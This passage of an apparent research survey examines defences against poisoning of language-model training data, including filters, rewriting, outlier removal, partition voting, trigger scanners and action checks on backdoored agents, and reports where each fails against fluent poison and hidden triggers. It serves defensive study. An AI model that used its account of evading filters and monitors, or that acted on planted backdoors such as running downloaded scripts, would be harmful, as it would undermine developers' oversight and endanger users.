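Text that quality filters remove may be worth keeping. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version if they trained for long enough. Adding documents made of random strings also did little harm to sufficiently large models.

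Mohri and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for all of Common Crawl, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. Filtering is therefore still worthwhile. But as computing power grows, developers may have good reasons to loosen their filters. Looser filters might let in spam that does little harm, but also targeted poison that could do a great deal. Mohri and colleagues expect an exception for false text that looks just like good text. In a brief check of four academic subjects, they found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least ten to one. That is reassuring about ordinary contributors, but an attacker can choose a subject that few pages cover.

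### Planted and natural comments compared

In the most direct evidence on fluent poison, reported earlier, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived the Olmo 3 filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider this small difference significant.

This pipeline discards 94.5% of poisoned pages, but it also discards 92.8% of pages with natural comments, so its high recall comes almost entirely from discarding nearly everything. One page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality cutoff for its topic.

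Such indiscriminate filtering affects the poison count much more than the poison rate. It cuts the number of planted comments to about an eighteenth, so someone planting a backdoor has to post 18 times as many. But suppose that planted comments make up 1% of all comments before filtering. Afterwards they make up

(0.01 × 5.5) ÷ (0.01 × 5.5 + 0.99 × 7.2) ≈ 0.77%.

The filters remove most of the honest comments on a subject as well as most of the attacker's, so an attacker whose claim competes with those honest comments is at very little disadvantage.

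### Rewriting by a model

Rewriting changes the text, so it can remove poison that every filter missed. In Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, GPT-4o mini paraphrased each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The full results cover four kinds of poison, with at least 250 pages for each.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages on which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
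| An instruction repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answer | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| A false claim that one company is better | The claim | 65.3% |

The rewriting model mostly dropped only the meaningless parts of the text. This makes rewriting a strong defence against backdoors with meaningless triggers, since a harmful answer without its trigger can't teach a model to respond to that trigger. Rewriting is a weak defence against belief manipulation, which works through the meaning of the text. The test didn't include triggers that fit naturally in a sentence, such as the file paths that Hu and colleagues used. A rewriting model might well keep those as useful technical details.

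Rewriting also protects only the text it replaces. If a developer trains on the original pages as well as the rewritten ones, the poison is still in the training data.

### Benchmarks as an alarm

A backdoor is unlikely to cause a large drop in scores on the benchmarks that developers routinely run on a finished model, though such a drop might reveal a problem with the data. If the backdoor's trigger appears in one input in a million, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing it even once.

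In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models, poisoning hardly changed the average score on general benchmarks (58.5% against 58.3%). On a test of commands after post-training, the poisoned models got the first part of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the dangerous command in at most 0.06% of samples, so even many ordinary tests might never reveal it.

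Belief manipulation affects every user, but usually on too few subjects to change an average score. For example, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports that the medical misinformation Alber and colleagues planted did not change the models' scores on standard language benchmarks.

Fine-tuning on concentrated poison can noticeably lower a model's benchmark scores, but a developer might not recognise the drop as a sign of poisoning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data as performing much like clean ones, though some of the gaps are larger than that suggests. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, a model fine-tuned on poisoned drug advice scored 61.2%, while its clean counterpart scored 67.7%. A developer who didn't know about the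 poison would have no clean counterpart for comparison, and 61.2% would not have looked unusual, because clean models fine-tuned for other medical tasks scored 61.6% and 64.3%.

### Filters tested on fine-tuning data

Two studies from 2026 tested filters on fine-tuning data rather than web-scraped pretraining data. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller and usually consist of questions and answers, so a developer can realistically check each example with a large model. Filters should therefore be more likely to work on them.

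In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data with ordinary-looking answers that made models favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to find them. The basic filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so catching 6% of the poison is no better than chance.

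Paraphrasing every answer helped more, though unevenly. For three of the four chosen subjects, it more than halved the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named the subject as its favourite. For the fourth, the United Kingdom, the rate rose from 36% to 52%.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied poison that made a model leak questions contributed by other people. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 honest ones and tried ten combinations of filter and text. Five combinations caught nothing. The best overall caught 38.8% of the poison, and only 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It would therefore leave about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data. In a separate test, 50 poisoned examples were enough to raise one model's rate of nearly word-for-word leaks from 2.4% to 8.8%.

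These results show that poison can escape filters much more thorough than those a developer could run on the whole web. They are weaker evidence that the attacks would work if the poison were planted on the web. The main datasets in *Phantom Transfer* consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and Draganov and colleagues found that the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. An outsider could not come close to that proportion in web-scale pretraining data.

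### Crude poison that looks like junk

The same filters can work very well on cruder attacks. The basic filters in *Phantom Transfer* caught every example of an older backdoor triggered by a made-up word. In *CPA-RAG* (2025), a study of text planted for retrieval, documents from an earlier attack often had a perplexity above 100, and removing the high-perplexity documents cut that attack's success rate to below 10%. The same filter changed the results of the study's own attack, which used fluent text, by no more than 5 percentage points.

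Filters do not always catch crude poison, however. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran three published attacks through filters, pairing each poisoned document with a clean original. One attack added a rare word to film reviews. With a perplexity filter, the poisoned reviews' survival rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than the originals'. In the three public text pipelines, which have no such filter, both versions survived at the same rate. Across all three attacks, the survival rates of poisoned and clean documents were within 6.4 points of each other.

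The evidence that junk defences fail is therefore strongest for fluent claims and preferences. Public filters barely distinguish these from honest text, and about two-thirds of them survive rewriting. The filters tested so far also do poorly against backdoors that use a meaningless trigger in otherwise normal prose, but rewriting usually destroys the trigger. Long stretches of gibberish are probably easy to catch, although Souly and colleagues did not test whether filters would catch the gibberish they used.

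Hu and colleagues argue that filters have little to detect in the agent backdoor, because its dangerous instruction sits in ordinary technical prose, but they did not run their documents through a filter. Graf and colleagues came closest to a complete test, but they measured the poison's survival in one experiment and trained models on fixed amounts of poison in another. None of these studies put working poison through a full web pipeline and then trained a model on the output.

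## Defences against targeted poisoning when the contributors are many

Security researchers have designed other defences specifically for targeted poisoning. Most look for traces an attacker is likely to leave, such as a file that changed after a dataset's makers listed it, a small cluster of odd documents, or a trigger. Spammers and vandals often leave none of these, and there are far more of them than most of these defences allow for.

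### Hashes of listed files

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string, called a hash. Changing one pixel of a picture produces a different hash. The makers of a dataset compute the hash of each picture when they list it, and publish the hash beside the web address. Anyone who downloads the picture later computes the hash again and discards the picture if the two hashes differ.

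Including a hash of each image in an image list stops the expired-domain attack, because the new owner of a domain can't supply a different picture with the old hash, but it works only if the download program checks the hashes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two older datasets that already had hashes, and found only one script per dataset that checked them. The researchers then added a check to the tool behind 75% of the requests to their own domains.

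The check also discards images that changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million images listed in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the original's hash.

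Hashes offer almost no protection against mass contributors, because they show only whether a file has changed. If a page was full of gambling spam when the dataset's makers listed it and still is, the hashes match. In a text dataset, the check could even make the data slightly worse by keeping an abandoned spam page and discarding an article whose author had since corrected a mistake.

### Removing outliers

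Outlier removal assumes that poison is unusual. In 2018, Tran and colleagues proposed a well-known version based on *spectral signatures*, which *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the defences that clean a dataset before training. It first needs a trial model that has learned from the suspect data:

1. Train a classifier on all the data, including any poison.
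2. For each class, record the vector (list of numbers) that represents each example inside the classifier.
3. Find the average vector, and the direction in which the examples vary most around it.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and train again.

The method works when the trigger has a strong effect on the classifier's internal vectors, which puts the poisoned examples together on one side. Suppose that a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance d from the clean ones, and that each group has variance σ² along that direction. The total variance is then

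σ² + ε(1 − ε)d².

With 5% poison at a distance of 10σ, the variance is 5.75 times its normal value, so the direction stands out. But at 0.00016%, the poison rate by tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest model, the poison would have to be about 790σ away just to double the variance. Spam that made up 2% of the data would double it at only about 7σ. On web text, the method might remove some of the spam and leave the poison. Web text also has no ready-made classes in which to look for outliers.

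The assumption that bad text is the minority can fail too. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples are bad, the good and bad examples are a distance d apart, and a filter scores each example by its squared distance from the average, removing the highest scores first. The average is εd from the good examples and (1 − ε)d from the bad ones. If 60% of the examples are bad, the good ones score 0.36d² and the bad ones 0.16d², so the filter removes the good ones first.

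Uncorrected machine translations may already make up most of the articles on some small-language Wikipedias. Volunteers on four of them estimate the share at 40% to 60%. An outlier filter might discard what fluent speakers wrote and keep the translations, even if nobody attacks the filter. The same can happen on a subject with ten reliable pages and fifty propaganda pages.

### Looking for a shared pattern

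Attackers can also disguise poisoned examples so that they no longer look unusual, even inside a trained model. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for patterns shared across pairs of images and captions, which are harder to hide. To plant a behaviour, the poisoned examples must push a model in the same direction, so they probably have something in common.

The filter first uses public models to turn every image and caption into a vector, then finds the ten nearest neighbours of each. In clean data, similar images tend to have similar captions. If an attacker has put captions about one target on pictures of many different things, the captions will be neighbours but the pictures won't. The filter's six measurements cover mismatches like this, phrases that recur across captions, and phrases whose removal makes a caption fit its picture's neighbours better.

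The next step is to rank the examples in several ways and look for those that repeatedly fall in the top tenth. The filter estimates where this suspicious group ends, which determines how many examples to remove. It can then revise the group by looking for uncommon phrases that its members share. The developer doesn't need to know which attack was used or what fraction of the data is poisoned.

Across 19 attack configurations, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the configurations, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after training on the filtered data, although one of those attacks had rarely succeeded even without filtering.

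Even high recall did not always stop an attack. Against one attack, the filter removed 91.3% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all the poison in a separate test brought the success rate down to 1.6%, so the examples the filter missed were enough to sustain the attack.

Li and colleagues also tried to make the filter fail. When they varied the poison rate of one attack, the filter found none of the poison at any of the four rates below 5%, though it still removed 10% of the data. In separate tests, rewording the target text did not change recall for this attack or for one other. For a third attack, using two wordings instead of one cut recall from 100% to 12.7% without weakening the attack.

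The filter removes data even when there is no poison to find:

| Poison-free data | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Datasets from a single source | 5% to 10% |
| Mixture of several sources | 20% |
| Images from CC3M, within the mixture | 41.4% |
| Images from COCO validation data, within the mixture | 5.7% |

CC3M's captions come from web pages, while people wrote COCO's captions for that dataset. The filter may therefore be flagging the ordinary messiness of web captions as suspicious, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

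Mass contributors can defeat the filter in two ways. Thousands of unrelated jokes and mistakes have no common pattern for it to find. A spam phrase can also escape if it appears on so many pages that it looks like normal language, because the filter's last step follows only phrases that are uncommon in the data as a whole. Without that rule, the filter might remove every caption that mentions a dog.

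Honest contributors can also produce a shared pattern, as when thousands of patients report the same side effect of a medicine and so teach a model one claim, just as an attacker would. The filter would also have much less information to use on plain text, since five of its six measurements compare images with captions.

### Training many models and taking a vote

Voting defences limit how many models any one document can affect, without trying to identify poison. In Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a hash function assigns each training example to one slice of the data. The developer trains a separate model on each slice, and the models vote on every answer. Each assignment depends only on the example's own content, so adding an example can't move the others to different slices.

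Suppose there are 1,000 slices, and 700 models vote for the right answer while 300 vote for a wrong one. Each poisoned document can change one slice and therefore, at worst, turn one vote from right to wrong. That narrows the gap by two, so the answer is safe against about

(700 − 300) ÷ 2 = 200

added documents. At exactly 200 the vote is tied, so the precise guarantee is 199 or 200, depending on how the system breaks ties. If the attacker can replace documents, the guarantee covers only about 100 replacements, because the old document and the new one may belong to different slices.

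This is a mathematical proof, and it holds whatever the poison contains. It covers fluent lies and attacks with no trigger, which defeat most filters. But it assumes that there are few bad documents. If a hash function spreads them at random over 1,000 slices, the expected numbers are:

| Bad documents | Slices with at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95 |
| 250 | 221 |
| 1,000 | 632 |
| 10,000 | Practically all 1,000 |
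| 1,000,000 | All 1,000, with about 1,000 bad documents each |

The proof counts a slice as lost if it contains even one bad document. Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee holds against at most 500 lost slices. With a million spam pages, every slice is lost, so the proof guarantees nothing.

The vote may still be right even when the guarantee is empty. If the web documents chosen for Olmo 3 were divided into 1,000 slices, each slice would hold about 3 million documents, and 1,000 spam pages would make up roughly 0.03% of a slice. If the spam was about gambling, most of the models would probably still answer a question about medicine correctly. But if all the spam praised one brand of vitamin pills, it would bias every model toward that brand, and voting would not help.

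The guarantee starts from the dataset the developer already has, and Ghitu and Wicker (2026) note in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the method doesn't assume this data is clean. A developer whose dataset contains a million spam pages can still prove that 200 more documents wouldn't change an answer, but the proof doesn't show that the answer was right before those documents arrived.

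Voting may work much better against a targeted adversary than the proof guarantees, though nobody has tested this at web scale. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents in one model's training set and worked with 250. If each slice's model had the same threshold, an attacker would need about 250 poisoned documents in each of 201 slices to overturn a 700 to 300 vote, or about 50,000 in total.

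Smaller experiments had similar results. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer, then compared an ordinary model with a vote among 20 models. In the case where the attack worked best on a single model, voting cut its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. A guarantee with 20 slices can cover at most 10 poisoned examples, so voting helped against far more poisoning than the guarantee covers.

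### Why frontier developers don't train this way

Levine and Feizi tested their method on small image sets. On handwritten digits, the guarantee covered more than 500 added or removed training images for at least half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, it covered only nine for the same share. Language is harder still, because each word a model writes affects the words that follow, and there are far more possible answers than image classes.

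Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. *Stability* means that an attacker can't change any word of an answer. *Validity* means only that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, which is often what matters and can be easier to guarantee. To calculate validity, they count the votes an attacker would have to take from the leading choices and give to the harmful one.

Researchers tested a voting defence on an agent that had to choose the right software tool for a task. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 slices, trained a model on each, and had the models vote on which tool to use. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different tool. The voting system chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

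However, all 500 models began as copies of the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. If poisoned web text had planted a backdoor in the pretrained model, all 500 copies would have inherited it and could have voted for the attacker's choice.

Protecting pretraining would mean pretraining each of the voting models separately. Dividing the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix among 1,000 models would give each about 5.9 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of only about 300 million parameters, half the size of the smallest model Souly and colleagues trained. A thousand models of that size can't be expected to match one large model on difficult tasks, however their votes are combined.

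Training many models instead of one wouldn't necessarily take longer. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) trained 16 narrow image classifiers in 2.9 hours altogether, compared with 5.3 hours for a single wide one. But classifying the test images took six to eight times as long, because all 16 had to run. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiment with 500 models, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics processor. Running the models in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware for every user.

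Slicing the data differently could make the guarantee less fragile against crowds. Wang and Feizi describe a variant that groups data by collection time, so that a short campaign can affect only a few slices, however much text it produces. Slicing by website would confine a spammer with a million pages on 50 sites to at most 50 slices, but it would do little against someone who comments on thousands of sites.

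### Searching a finished model for triggers

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, from 2026, relies on the fact that models tend to memorise poisoned examples. It has the model generate text freely, collects strings that keep recurring, and tests which of them change the model's output and internal attention as a trigger would.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models with a more variable backdoor, which made them write insecure code. These are good results for models of up to 14 billion parameters. However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner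 with a true rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms in about one such test in 18.

Triggers without fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The paper's scoring method ranked this text second, between two meaningless numerical strings.

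Another approach inspects the model's parameters without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that can rank one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. It succeeded in 12 of 14 cases where the attacker had left the layers used to compute it untouched, and in 10 of 12 where the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage. The models had acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the method would work on models poisoned during pretraining.

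A backdoor can have side effects that reveal it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding triggers without access to the training data, reports that some poisoned models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness and became easier to jailbreak. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents showed no drop in general ability, so developers can't rely on side effects to detect a backdoor.

None of these scanners can detect a fault that doesn't depend on a trigger. A model that always prefers Citroën to Renault has no hidden string to recover, whether it learned the preference from one attacker or a thousand enthusiasts. The same is true of a model that has learned bad Greenlandic grammar. A scanner that relies on memorised text may also mistake spam for a trigger, because a model can memorise a slogan from thousands of advertisements just as it can memorise a trigger.

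### Waiting before copying a page

Some defences don't depend on who wrote the bad text. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism and timed attacks in the same way, so giving them more time before a snapshot becomes final should help with both.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposes two ways to do this. The program that copies Wikipedia could go through the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when it will reach a particular one. The study puts the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If copying took 24 hours, a bad edit made at a random time would still be live when the program arrived in only about

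2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 10%

of cases. This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The study estimates that editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day would therefore leave about a fifth as many bad edits in the copy as waiting five minutes. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete true statements.

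These estimates come from Wikipedia's editing records, not from a trial of either method. Few models would perform worse with an encyclopedia that is a day out of date. The delay probably helps much more against timed attacks than against ordinary vandalism, because most of the bad text in a copy is probably old and waiting another day would remove little of it.

Waiting also helps less wherever few people check pages, which includes most of the web outside Wikipedia.

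### Records of where text came from

A developer who keeps the address and crawl date of every document can act when somebody identifies a bad source. After an investigation like DFRLab's, the developer could remove a propaganda network's pages from the next training set and check which existing models trained on them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* also suggests public logs of addresses and hashes, so that everyone can confirm they received the same data.

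Such records can also guide training before anyone has found a problem. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Neither team tested its suggestion, but giving those pages less weight should reduce the influence of both spammers and attackers, since both use them.

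Developers can also limit how much text any one site supplies. If a spammer had 10,000 pages spread evenly over ten sites, a cap of 100 pages per site would reduce the spammer's share to 1,000 pages. But the cap would not remove any of 6,300 comments spread over 6,300 sites, so it works best against contributors who concentrate their text on a few sites. Limiting how often each page is repeated would help too, because pipelines such as Olmo 3's deliberately repeat high-scoring pages, along with any poison they contain.

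A developer could also trust only claims that many websites agree on. An attacker would then have to plant a false claim on more sites, but spammers and people who copy a popular hoax already produce such agreement. The rule would also exclude true claims that only one specialist has published.

All these measures remove text written by people who may have good reasons to write anonymously or in small groups. Patients discuss illnesses under false names, and a small language community may have only one active forum. A cap on the amount of text from each site could also remove much of the Wikipedia text in languages that have little else online.

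Small-language communities are especially exposed to poisoning. An attacker needs less text to saturate a small language, according to Graf and colleagues, and timed edits were more likely to get into many of the smaller Wikipedias, according to the 2022 estimates. A single worldwide filtering rule would therefore remove the most text from the languages that most need good text. Paying fluent speakers to review a small collection might protect these languages better, but it would cost far more than an automatic filter.

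### Separating comments from the page

Because most quality filters judge an article and its comments together, Graf and colleagues suggest either removing comments before training or filtering them separately.

Filtering comments separately from articles would fix two weaknesses of ordinary junk filters. A perplexity filter can miss a short burst of gibberish in a comment when it scores the comment together with a long article, but the gibberish would stand out if the filter scored the comment alone. Identical comments under thousands of different articles would also become easy to find. These improvements would catch ordinary comment spam as well as crude targeted poison, but a few thousand fluent, differently worded comments would still look like honest opinions.

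Removing all comments would close this route and affect few crawled pages, but it would discard corrections, first-hand experience and answers to technical questions. Forum pages consist of users' posts, so a rule that removed everything users wrote would leave those pages empty.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from different months and treating newly added comments as riskier. This would delay an attacker who wants quick results and give site owners time to delete spam. However, almost every honest comment was also new at some point, so newness alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

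### Checking an agent's actions

Some poison will probably get through, so Hu and colleagues argue that checking each action before it runs is the more practical defence for agents. Whatever the trigger was, their backdoored agent had to issue a command that downloaded and ran a script. A system can look for such commands without having access to the training data or knowing that a backdoor exists.

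The agent's owner can run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer where a bad command can do less damage. The owner can also give the agent only the permissions its task requires, restrict it to a list of approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. Pallakonda and colleagues put a series of checks on the tools their credential-stealing agent tried to use.

Some monitors examine the model's internal activity instead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used this activity to detect that a backdoor was about to act. Given one triggered and one normal case, they would rank the triggered one as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. Researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, so the figure may be lower for a backdoor that an attacker has designed to avoid detection.

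Checks on actions also protect against accidents. An agent that has learned a destructive command from a badly written tutorial is as dangerous as one that learned it from an attacker, and a sandbox limits the damage in both cases.

The main drawback of checking an agent's commands is that it can interrupt useful work. Programmers often download and run installation scripts for legitimate reasons, and a rule against all such commands would block these too. If an agent runs 1,000 harmless commands a day and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, somebody has to review ten false alarms daily, and may soon start approving them without reading. A sandbox also can't stop a chatbot from recommending the wrong vaccine or car, because a recommendation involves no action to block.
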